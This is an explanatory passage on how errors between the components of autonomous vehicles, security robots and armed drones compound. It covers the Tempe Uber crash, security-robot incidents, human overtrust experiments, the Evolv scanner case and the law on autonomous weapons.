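Most of the good evidence about such failures comes from self-driving cars. They have much the same kinds of parts as a patrol robot, and after a serious crash investigators publish what each part did, sometimes to a tenth of a second. Security robots are slower and do less damage, so investigators rarely examine their failures in such detail. A car crash at 45 mph is a reasonable guide to how one part of a patrol robot can give another wrong information, though not to how badly the robot could hurt someone.

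### Small errors that multiply

Suppose an encounter in the car park goes well only if six components all give the right result, and each is right 99 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is

0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94

About six encounters in 100 therefore go wrong, although no component is wrong in more than one. With 20 encounters a night, the chance of a night without any failure is

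(0.99⁶)²⁰ = 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30

so about 70 per cent of nights contain at least one. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise six components with 99 per cent accuracy, and the owner will still find a mistake in the log most mornings.

Real errors are seldom independent, and when every component has to be right, overlapping errors cause fewer failed encounters than independent ones. If all six components failed in exactly the same encounters, the robot would get 99 per cent of encounters right, and only about 18 per cent of nights would contain a failure.

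Errors can also cluster on particular nights. The robot in the first calculation makes about 1.2 mistakes a night on average. If they all fell on the one night in ten when it rains, the robot would get about 12 of that night's 20 encounters wrong and none on the other nine. The share of nights with a failure would drop from 70 to 10 per cent, but an intruder who waited for rain would have a better than even chance of the robot making a mistake.

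A backup is less useful when it tends to fail at the same time as the system it backs up. If two detectors each miss 5 per cent of intruders and their failures are independent, both will miss only 0.25 per cent. If the same fog blinds both, they may miss the same 5 per cent, in which case the second detector adds no protection.

### Guesses passed on as facts

The detector gives each box a score, but the behaviour tree takes only a yes or a no, so engineers choose a threshold, perhaps 0.5. A box that scores 0.51 then starts the same investigation as one that scores 0.99, because the behaviour tree never receives the score. A Kalman filter avoids this problem by passing on an error estimate along with the position.

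Even a high score can mean less than it seems to when the thing detected is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of intruders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, and that one person in 1,000 is an intruder. Among 100,000 people there are 100 intruders, of whom it flags 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 others. The share of its alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087

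or about 9 per cent. If the detector sends the orchestrator the word "intruder", that word is wrong more than nine times in ten. This is close to the proportion of false alarms that Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, attributes to older security systems, so a dismal alarm record does not prove that anybody bought a bad detector. The detector may be quite good and intruders scarce.

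Requiring a second detector to agree greatly reduces false alarms if the two detectors' errors are independent. With the same error rates, the pair would flag about 90 intruders and ten other people, so 90 per cent of their alarms would be right, but they would miss twice as many intruders as one detector alone. If both detectors flag the same innocent people, for example because both were trained on the same footage, the share of correct alarms stays at 9 per cent.

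### Clashing assumptions, shared causes and missing categories

Two parts can each work as intended but rely on different assumptions about what a result means. The man who keeps stepping behind a van can get a first warning each time because the behaviour tree treats each tracking number as a different person, while the tracker is only meant to give one number to each more or less unbroken view of somebody. The tracker's engineers could reasonably say that it met its specification.

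One cause can also disable several parts at once. If the power fails, the car park goes dark, the wireless network drops out and the charging dock stops working. The detector then performs worst just when the robot can neither send a picture to the guard nor recharge. An engineer who multiplied the separate probabilities of these failures would wrongly conclude that they almost never happen together.

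Failures are hardest to find by testing parts when they arise from a situation that no part represents. Every component of the simplest patrol robot may give a correct result about the man with the head injury, but the robot still has nowhere to record that he is hurt. A similar failure happened on a public road in 2018.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car had been travelling at about 45 mph. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

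The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was still about 350 feet away. The software then labelled her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Switches between staying still and continuing along that lane |
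| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used the labels to predict where things would go. It expected a vehicle or a bicycle in a lane to follow that lane. It treated an "other" as stationary, since an unknown object has no obvious destination. It assigned pedestrians on a crossing the goal of reaching the far side, but assigned no such goal to people elsewhere on the road. It could predict their path only from their movement, and only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never labelled her as one.

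It might still have predicted her path from her successive positions, but the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. The sensors measured the woman moving steadily towards the car's path for over four seconds, but after each label change the predictor received her as a new object with no earlier positions.

At 1.2 seconds the software registered an emergency, which by Uber's definition meant that avoiding a crash would take very hard braking. It then suppressed the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently, and because the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if the danger was real. The software did not alert her when the delay began.

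After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually. Even without the delay, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted deceleration of 7 m/s², because the software let deceleration rise by no more than 5 m/s² each second. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the 39 mph impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

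The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety management, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. An attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash or make it less severe. But the operator was also part of the system, and the braking software relied on her for a second in which she had no warning that she was needed.

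The car logged no sensor or system failure on that trip. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The missing category covered a common situation, which the designers had left to the operator to handle.

The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for which command to carry out if both systems sent one. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo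 was assessing its own product. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also tested the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

### What changed, and what went wrong next

By the end of 2018, Uber had changed each of these rules. Its software kept an object's history when the label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the one-second delay, even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber also left Volvo's automatic braking on, ran the radars on separate frequencies, and added a rule for conflicting commands. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car from hitting her. The simulation is good evidence that Uber had fixed this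 failure, but weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because the engineers knew which crash they had to avoid.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) shows from the reports Cruise commissioned that the taxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet. The collision detector had labelled the crash a side impact, so, according to Cruise, the taxi pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. Cruise says a map error also contributed, because the map did not show that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

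One of the taxi's cameras had the woman's lower legs in view the whole time. The taxi finally stopped when its software detected wheel slip and treated it as a fault in the taxi's motion, because it had not registered that a person was trapped. Exponent, the engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, identified no hardware or software failure. Cruise maintains that the taxi could not have avoided hitting her. But Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, cites Exponent's finding that braking as soon as she entered the taxi's lane would have prevented any contact. Cruise changed the software and filed a recall.

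Two years later, on 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic signals and mobile networks, and driverless taxis belonging to Waymo stopped and blocked traffic, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals by treating them as four-way stops. But the cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and the blackout produced so many requests that the answers came late.

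Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says Waymo cars caused a 40-minute delay for an ambulance carrying a patient. Waymo has since begun an update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reports.

A security company with one analyst for 60 robots would run the same risk. If each alert takes two minutes to check and the robots send a total of 15 an hour, the analyst is busy half the time. If a power cut triggers alerts from all 60 robots at once, the last robot waits two hours.

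### The record of security robots

The best-known injury involving a security robot happened on 7 July 2016 at the Stanford Shopping Center in California, where a K5 collided with a 16-month-old boy. Knightscope (2016) reported that the robot veered left to avoid him, that he ran backwards into it, and that it stopped as he fell. The Robot Report quotes his mother as saying that it hit his head, knocked him face down and kept moving. She also said, according to Fortune (2016), that it ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break. The shopping centre took its robots off patrol while it investigated, according to The Mercury News' *Stanford Shopping Center* (2016).

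Knightscope called the incident a "freakish accident" and apologised. It said the robot's sensors had registered no vibration and its motors had registered no obstacle. Like the car in Tempe, the robot reported no fault. Its readings are consistent with stopping in time, but equally consistent with a 300-pound robot whose sensors could not register a toddler's foot.

The company also cited more than 35,000 hours of operation without a reported incident. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one incident every 11,700 hours, or about three in four years for a robot on duty around the clock. The figure also leaves out any incidents that went unreported. The boy's mother said a guard had told her that another child had been hurt days before, though that claim is second-hand.

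In 2017 a Knightscope robot fell into a fountain in Washington, D.C. According to 404 Media, the company joked about it on Twitter, and Li told the New York Times that the company was investigating and would supply a new robot for free. Neither response explained the fall. A bad map, a missed edge or a skidding wheel could each have caused it, so the fall alone doesn't show which part failed.

A 2024 trial at San Antonio International Airport is a closer example of a failure between parts. An airport spokesperson told 404 Media that the robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and navigating, and did not respond efficiently to a door alarm. Responding to a door alarm requires an alarm signal, a location, a route and a decision to go, and the spokesperson did not say which of these had failed. After a month, the airport turned down a $21,000 one-year lease.

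These cases belong to a larger record of cancelled programmes. Proof News's 2026 count, at least 13 ended programmes out of at least 21 since 2015, comes to 62 per cent of the deployments it found, but that is not a failure rate. The reporters worked from news articles and calls to contract holders, and a robot that is removed makes a better story than one that is renewed. Some of the programmes were also pilots with a planned end. 404 Media's explanations for particular endings, including one police lease that ended in 2021, vary widely:

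| Programme | Reason given for its end | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio airport | Trouble with badges, communication and navigation | Technical |
| Dublin, Ohio | Did not meet operational needs; identified no criminal incidents | Unclear benefit |
| Salem, Oregon | No further funding | Cost |
| New York police robot dog | Public outcry over surveillance | Politics |
| Times Square subway station | The pilot expired; the city did not explain why it was not renewed | Unknown |
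| IDEA Tempe, a mixed-use campus | None | Unknown |

Only San Antonio gave a clearly technical reason for withdrawing robots. The New York robot dog could climb stairs and carried cameras and an intercom, and it may have been withdrawn because the people it would have watched objected to those capabilities. At IDEA Tempe, a visitor, Adam Pioth, filmed himself outwitting a robot that had ordered him to leave. He later noticed that the robots no longer shouted at him. Instead, they would pause, face him and continue very slowly. Some time later, the robots were no longer there.

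The robots' benefit is hard to measure. Complaints about Salem's parking garage are "drastically down" since the robots left, but a police sergeant could not say whether the cause was new traffic-calming devices or a lasting effect of the patrols. Knightscope promotes its robots with clients' reports of falling crime, including a 46 per cent reduction at one site. Without a comparison to a similar site that had no robot, it is also unclear whether the robots caused such reductions.

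Li declined to answer 404 Media's questions about the ended programmes, saying instead that technology and people work best together. Daxbot, which supplied the robots in Salem and at IDEA Tempe, did not respond when asked why those contracts had ended. It has moved into checking pavements for disabled access, with contracts in at least nine cities.

Knightscope (2026) reported revenue of $8.7 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 177 per cent on a year earlier, but $6.6 million of it came from Knightscope Security Force, a business it had acquired. Revenue from the rest of the company fell from $3.1 million to $2.1 million, mostly because product sales dropped from $1.2 million to $0.1 million. Services outside the acquired business stayed at about $2 million. The company also reported about $27 million in renewals, bookings and client awards since May.

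Some customers may now get their robots as part of a guarding contract, so these figures do not show that demand for robots has fallen. But given these figures, the growth is not evidence that robots are succeeding where earlier ones failed. The quarterly loss also grew, from $9.5 million to $11.8 million, and in December Knightscope (2026) announced plans to cut operating cash costs by about $24 million a year.

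### The case for separate parts

Engineers who prefer separate parts have a good argument against replacing them all with one large neural network that turns camera images directly into movement, though the many failures between parts make that option appealing. Much of the evidence for their argument comes from the Tempe investigation.

Investigators could work out what went wrong because one part of the software passed the label "bicycle" to another and the car recorded it. Uber could then correct the tracking, the predictions and the braking separately. If a single network had been driving, the record would have held images, steering commands and, in between, millions of numbers with no agreed meaning. Retraining the network on similar scenes might have fixed the fault, but it could also have changed how the car behaved at roundabouts, because the same numbers affect its behaviour in both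 situations.

Separate parts can also guard against one another's errors. Volvo's emergency brake was a narrow component that other organisations could test without knowing anything about Uber's system. On a patrol robot, a simple obstacle sensor can cut power to the wheels whatever command the orchestrator has sent. This protection matters most when the orchestrator is a language model, because its actions are harder to predict.

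A large network allows some of this too. Testers can try the whole network on thousands of situations, and engineers can put the same obstacle sensor in front of it. A network also doesn't have to give a woman with a bicycle one of four labels, so it need not lose her past movements when the label changes. Only tests of the whole vehicle can show whether it uses that information well.

Testing every part also doesn't show that the parts work together. Uber's predictor needed stable labels, so a new detector that was right more often but changed its labels more often could have made the car more dangerous while scoring better in its own test. Volvo's brake was well tested, but it was switched off.

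Engineers can also test the connections by causing the failures on purpose. In an empty car park, they can switch a dummy's label from "person" to "other" every half-second and check that the robot still stops. They can turn off the lights and the network at the same time. They can also lay the dummy on the ground, leave the guard's phone unanswered, and see where the robot is when its battery reaches 20 per cent.

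## What follows when people overestimate a robot

A robot's fault does more harm when people expect too much of the robot. For example, two guards might receive the same picture of the man with the head injury. One knows that the robot sends this alert for anybody who stays too long, so she looks closely. The other believes that the alert would mention an injury, so he doesn't look right away.

### Trust that fits the machine

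*Overtrust* is relying on a machine for more than it can do. *Undertrust* is relying on it for less than it can do, as when a guard ignores a detector that finds people in the dark better than she does. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) add in *Trust in the Danger Zone* that this match should come from an accurate understanding of the machine's strengths and weaknesses.

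A patrol robot's outputs therefore deserve different levels of trust. Its coordinates deserve a lot, its "person" label deserves less, and the lack of an injury report is no evidence that nobody is hurt. Someone who trusts or distrusts all of these equally is likely to be wrong about at least one.

Calibrated trust also differs from doing what the machine suggests. Suppose only 8.7 per cent of a detector's alarms are right, as in the earlier example with scarce intruders, and checking one takes a guard ten minutes. Checking is worthwhile if

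0.087 × L > 10, so L > 115

where L is the cost of missing an intruder, measured in minutes of the guard's time. If a missed intruder costs more than about two hours of work, she should check every alarm while believing hardly any of them.

Some researchers measure trust in robots by asking people about it, while others watch whether people do what a robot tells them. The two methods have produced rather different results.

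### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known experiment used a staged fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how volunteers, mostly college students, followed a robot to a conference room. The robot was brightly coloured and had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one.

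The volunteers then filled in a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door. Meanwhile the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Anyone who opened the door saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteers had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly minutes earlier. The sample is small, but if 13 out of 13 people follow a robot they have just seen get lost, the true share who would do so is probably at least 79 per cent (0.05^(1/13)).

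Following the robot may have been reasonable, though. It pointed to a real exit, the familiar route was full of smoke, and a robot that cannot find a conference room might still have correct information about fire exits. The volunteers may also have trusted the university not to put a useless robot in its hallway.

The follow-up tests are better evidence of overtrust, though they were only exploratory. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not go back out the safe way they had come in. Some headed for the room even though furniture blocked it. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Its researchers suggest that people under time pressure saw the robot as an authority figure.

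People in a burning car park could trust a patrol robot to guide them, even if nobody intended it to do so. If its behaviour tree has no branch for fires, the robot will continue its round, and a frightened driver may follow it to the next waypoint.

### Letting a robot through a locked door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in. A hidden operator drove it and chose its lines from a short list. Signs at the doors warned residents not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who had entered that way.

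The experiment consisted of 72 trials with 108 people. In one version, the robot carried a box of cookies and claimed to be delivering for Robot Grub, a company the researchers had invented. In another, it stood inside and asked to be let out.

| What the robot asked | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To come in, without a disguise | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To come in, with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |
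| To go out, without a disguise | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |

Carrying a box of cookies raised the share of people on their own who let the robot in from 19 to 76 per cent. The cookies gave the robot an obvious reason to be there, though they didn't prove who had sent it. People who met the robot without cookies often called the situation "weird" and said they could not tell what the robot was for. A member of one group asked whether it had "swipe", meaning an access card. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in.

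In 15 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb. People helped the robot anyway in 13 of those trials, compared with 29 of the other 57. The difference could be due to chance, and the interviews may also have contributed to it. The researchers asked helpers about their concerns but asked people who had refused why they refused, so some helpers may have thought of a bomb only when asked. It is still alarming that suspecting a bomb did not reliably stop people from helping. Booth and colleagues suggest that students may have assumed somebody else would deal with the possible threat.

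The researchers used a broad definition of overtrust that included every successful entry. Students also hold doors for human strangers, and the experiment did not include one for comparison. The paper cites an American government report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Politeness and laziness may explain much of the robot's success, though the building's owner still has a robot with a camera inside.

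### What viewers say about a guard robot

People sound more cautious when researchers ask for their opinion. Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, showed 200 people a two-minute video of a robot guarding a secure area. In the video, the robot checks two visitors' badges and lets them through. It refuses a third visitor, who looks confused and comes closer to scan his badge again. The robot gives a final warning, announces that force is authorised, and drives him off with a bright strobe light. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

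The viewers rated how much they would want such a robot in various places, on a scale from 1 to 5. Military installations averaged 3.46, government buildings 3.06, high-crime neighbourhoods 2.74, college campuses 2.57, hospitals 2.40 and homes 2.00. Women trusted the robot slightly more than men did, but everybody in the video was a man, so men may have found it easier to imagine themselves in the place of the man with the strobe in his eyes.

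Later studies varied what viewers learned about a similar robot. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), with 320 participants, the robot's reliability and stated intentions both affected how trustworthy it seemed. Reliability also affected trust, which in this research means willingness to depend on the robot. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024), 340 participants trusted a robot described as having benevolent intentions more than one described as meant to protect itself. Intentions seemed to matter most when the robot had some discretion over whether to act on them.

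Reliability is a good reason to trust a guard robot, but a description of the robot's intentions is a good reason only if it matches a rule in the software, such as "call a person before using the light". Any manufacturer can write that its robot cares about visitors, whether or not the software contains such a rule.

Because these experiments gave different people different versions, they can show that changing the description changes people's opinions, but not what a viewer would do at the gate with a badge that doesn't work. The viewers sat at a computer with nothing at stake, and Gallimore and colleagues did not check whether they believed the robot could hurt anyone. People may act very differently in a real situation. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that in earlier simulations, without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, but they followed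 one when there was smoke.

### Sensing weapons or reading motives

Claiming to detect bad intentions is very different from claiming to detect a knife. Lin and colleagues tested whether people treat these claims differently when a robot makes them. In a simulated town, 118 students each played a soldier checking a motorcade's route, stopping at 24 scenes. About 20 seconds into each stop, an unseen robot sent a text message saying whether the place was safe or threatening, and why.

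For half the students, the reasons were physical, such as chemicals, heat or the outline of a weapon on an X-ray image. For the other half, they were psychological, such as stress the robot inferred from the temperature of a face, or hostility it inferred from posture and speech. The scenes were otherwise identical for both groups, and ranged from tidy streets to boarded-up buildings with smoke, abandoned packages and people making angry gestures.

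The researchers expected more trust in the physical sensors but found no overall difference. Average trust was about 3.5 out of 5 in both groups, so the students accepted mind-reading about as readily as metal detection. The instructions may have contributed to this result, because they told everyone that the technologies already existed or were under development and asked them to judge how plausible the technologies were in general.

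Whether the robot's verdict matched the surroundings did make a large difference. Trust averaged around 4 when the robot called a tidy street safe or a ruined one threatening, and about 2.5 when its verdict clashed with what the students could see. This counts against the idea that people simply defer to robots. The students' reaction also makes sense, because a larger share of alarms is false where real threats are rare, as with the scarce intruders.

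Suppose a robot detects 90 per cent of real threats and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of safe places. In a quiet street, where the chance of a threat is 5 per cent, an alarm is correct about 32 per cent of the time. In a dangerous street, where the chance is 70 per cent, it is correct about 95 per cent of the time. A sensible person should therefore trust the same alarm much less in the quiet street.

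It is impossible to say whether the students discounted the robot's verdicts by the right amount, because nobody defined which scenes really contained a threat. There is also little evidence on clear mismatches between a scene's appearance and the verdict, since only one tidy scene came with a "threat" verdict and only one ruined scene with a "safe" verdict. In the tidy scene, seven people stood near a bus stop while the robot reported either a hidden weapon or agitated speech that the student could not hear. A robot is most useful when it detects something its human partner can't, yet the students gave it rather little credit in this scene. That could be good calibration or undertrust.

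The two kinds of robot differed more in who trusted them. Before the task, the students answered questionnaires about robots. Among those whose robot claimed to read motives, confidence in such robots correlated with trust during the task at 0.42, compared with −0.10 among those with the weapon-sensing robot. General willingness to rely on robots showed a similar pattern (0.44 against 0.07), but that difference did not hold up in a stricter analysis.

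One explanation is that people think of a motive-reading robot as a teammate and a weapon-sensing robot as a tool, so different attitudes affect their trust in each. The results fit this only partly. Confidence in robots that make physical measurements should have predicted trust in the weapon-sensing robot, but it too predicted trust only in the motive-reading one. A simpler reading is that people rely more on their existing beliefs about robots when a robot claims to detect motives. With a correlation of 0.42, the students' attitudes still accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in their trust (0.42²).

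This suggests that two supervisors at a security company could receive the same alert, "hostile intent detected", and treat it differently because of opinions they held before they were hired. Lin and colleagues propose choosing operators with moderate attitudes, or adapting the training so that people inclined to see the machine as a teammate are told more about the mistakes it can make. However, they tested students in what may have felt like a video game, and experienced guards may behave differently.

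### The price of charm

Manufacturers can also raise expectations through a robot's manner. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes a 2026 experiment in which 50 men each talked to a humanoid robot called Pepper. A hidden operator controlled the robot from a script. It made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" with half the men, and delivered the same lines without moving to the rest.

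The men chose survival equipment for a desert island and ranked paintings, and the robot tried to change their minds. It behaved well for two rounds. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, argued illogically, interrupted the men, and asked them to repeat themselves. Its influence on their choices fell by more than half.

Reported trust dropped for both versions of the robot, but the drop was tied to what people then did only with the expressive one. Brain activity associated with thinking about other minds also rose when the expressive robot misbehaved, as if the men took its errors as bad manners. The chain from brain activity to hormones to trust to choices comes from exploratory analyses and needs to be replicated. Boredom may also have contributed to the fall in influence, because the bad round always came last, and by a third similar discussion people might have stopped listening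 even to a perfectly logical robot.

These men lost trust after errors, whereas the volunteers in the smoke followed a robot they had seen fail. The experiments differ too much for either to refute the other. In the Drexel experiment, the robot gave a bad argument about the choice the person was making, and the person was calm and could see the flaw. In the smoke experiment, the robot's earlier error concerned a conference room, and the person had seconds to decide.

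People could therefore trust a polite security robot too little on ordinary nights and too much in an emergency. Staff who see it make small social mistakes might start to ignore it, while a visitor who has never encountered it might follow it anywhere.

### Guards removed and checks skipped

An exaggerated opinion of a robot does little damage until somebody makes a decision on the strength of it. The most obvious decision is to send the night guard home. The saving appears in the next month's accounts, but the loss may not appear for years. Suppose a car park has an emergency that only a person could handle about once every two years. The chance that a six-month trial passes without one is

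e^(−0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.78

so nearly four trials in five would end with no sign that anything was missing. The manager would have honest evidence that the robot had managed without a guard for six months, and no evidence about the event for which the guard was most useful.

A human supervisor helps only if they keep checking the robot's recommendations. If 1 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, a supervisor who catches nine errors in ten reduces the error rate to 0.1 per cent. After months of approving correct recommendations, the same supervisor may glance at each picture for a second and catch only two errors in ten. The rate of uncaught errors then rises to 0.8 per cent, eight times as high. The log looks the same because it records an approval whether the supervisor studied the picture or only glanced at it.

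The operator in the Uber car in Tempe was a supervisor of this kind. A company can measure the problem before an accident happens by occasionally inserting a made-up incident and checking whether the supervisor reacts. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using machines that sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag. The company could also give supervisors fewer alerts and more time for each. A single analyst watching an entire site, as Knightscope advertises, may well have time to examine very little of what is visible.

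A robot's mistakes can do even more harm when it has the authority to act on them. Suppose 1,000 people with valid badges pass a gate every day and the badge reader wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them. If a rejection brings a guard to the gate, the result is ten short conversations a day. If it leads to a locked door, ten people are late, and one of them might be a doctor. If the robot may use force on anyone who doesn't walk away, some of the ten will come closer to try their badge again, as the confused man did in the video. The badge reader is equally accurate in all three cases, but the more authority the robot has, the fewer chances there are to correct an error before somebody gets hurt.

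So it seems reasonable to give a robot more authority over actions that people can easily reverse. Within limits, it can open a gate for a parcel van on its own, but if it refuses entry, it should offer a way to reach a person. Force is the hardest case because it can't be undone. Requiring the robot to ask a person for permission makes it safe only if that person pays enough attention, which is difficult for the supervisor described earlier, who has one second for each picture.

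### Scanners that promised to find every weapon

People sometimes overestimate a machine because of its sales material. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which makes walk-through security scanners for places such as schools and stadiums. Evolv's marketing said the scanners used AI to find weapons and ignore harmless belongings, so people could walk through without emptying their pockets.

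The FTC alleged that these claims were deceptive. According to its complaint, the scanners missed weapons in schools while reacting to laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, they missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. The school then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached about 50 per cent.

The scanner's threshold can cause both missed knives and false alarms, because lowering it catches more knives but also flags more binders. At a school with 1,000 students, a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent means about 500 searches every morning. The school would need many more staff, or the staff would start waving students through, which would make it easier to bring in a knife. To judge how safe the school will be, a buyer has to consider the scanner, its threshold and the staff beside it together.

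Evolv settled under an order that bars it from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, speed and labour savings, and that allowed certain school customers to cancel their contracts. Evolv did not admit wrongdoing and said the dispute concerned its past marketing, not whether the scanners were useful. No court tried the allegations, so the case is better evidence of how a system of sensors, software and guards can be oversold than of how well this one works. The claims about labour savings matter because a school that believes them may remove the people who would have caught the scanner's mistakes.

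### Armed drones and the law of war

With an armed drone, the same overestimate can kill people. A drone that finds a person, follows him across a field and keeps him in the centre of its image looks as though it has selected an enemy. Narrow components detect and track well, but the law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, which is a different task. The law's main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts this basic duty.

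| What a component might report | What the law asks |
|---|---|
| "Person, 0.91" | Is he a fighter or a civilian? If in doubt, the attacker must treat him as a civilian |
| Person 17 is carrying a long object | If he is a civilian, is he taking a direct part in the fighting at this moment? |
| Person 17 has stopped moving | Is he taking cover, or is he wounded and unable to fight? |
| Both arms are above the shoulders | Is he surrendering? |
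| There are six people near a vehicle | Would the expected harm to civilians be excessive compared with the military advantage? |

Engineers could add a component for raised arms, much as the Carnegie Mellon students added one for people lying down. It would recognise some surrenders but miss those signalled only by a white cloth, a dropped rifle or a shout, and it could wrongly flag a man who raises his arms to shield his eyes from the sun. No picture can answer the last question in the table, because the military advantage depends on the commander's plan, so a better detector score would not help.

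Human soldiers also get these questions wrong, sometimes through fear or anger, which a drone does not have. A fair comparison would give both the same difficult cases and count the errors. Tests on clear images of vehicles would provide little evidence of how accurately a drone would classify a wounded man.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, called for new binding rules to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, as well as any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on targets, on the time and area of operation, and on use where civilians are present, with a human able to intervene. Its objections are both practical and ethical. The ethical objection applies even to a drone that classifies people perfectly, because a sensor and a program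 would still determine whether someone dies.

The US defence department takes a different approach in its directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each attack. The directive also calls for realistic testing, review of many such weapons by senior officials, and training that teaches operators what the system can and cannot do. It therefore relies on operators matching their trust to the system's abilities, which the trust experiments call calibration. How well this would work in combat is uncertain, since the volunteers in Georgia Tech's hallway had seen the robot's limits and still followed it.

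States that oppose a ban, including the United States, Russia, India and Israel, have variously argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that a treaty would be premature, or that greater precision could spare civilians. However, a drone that hits exactly what it aims at spares civilians only if its target has been correctly identified as not a civilian.

Most governments want to go further, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for more consultations on autonomous weapons. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts had until 2026 to agree on elements of a possible instrument. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Even if the group agreed on the elements, states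 would still have to negotiate a treaty.

### Who answers for the harm

When a drone or robot built from narrow AI parts hurts somebody, every party may have a plausible excuse. The maker of the detector can say the detector met its specification, the company that assembled the robot can say it bought a good detector, and the site owner can point out that a supervisor was on duty. The supervisor can reply that she had one second to look at the picture. If each party is judged only on its own part, the injured person may find nobody to sue.

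A prosecutor concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the death in Tempe. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She had been looking at her phone, but she had not switched off Volvo's emergency braking or added the one-second delay, and she could not have corrected either from the driver's seat.

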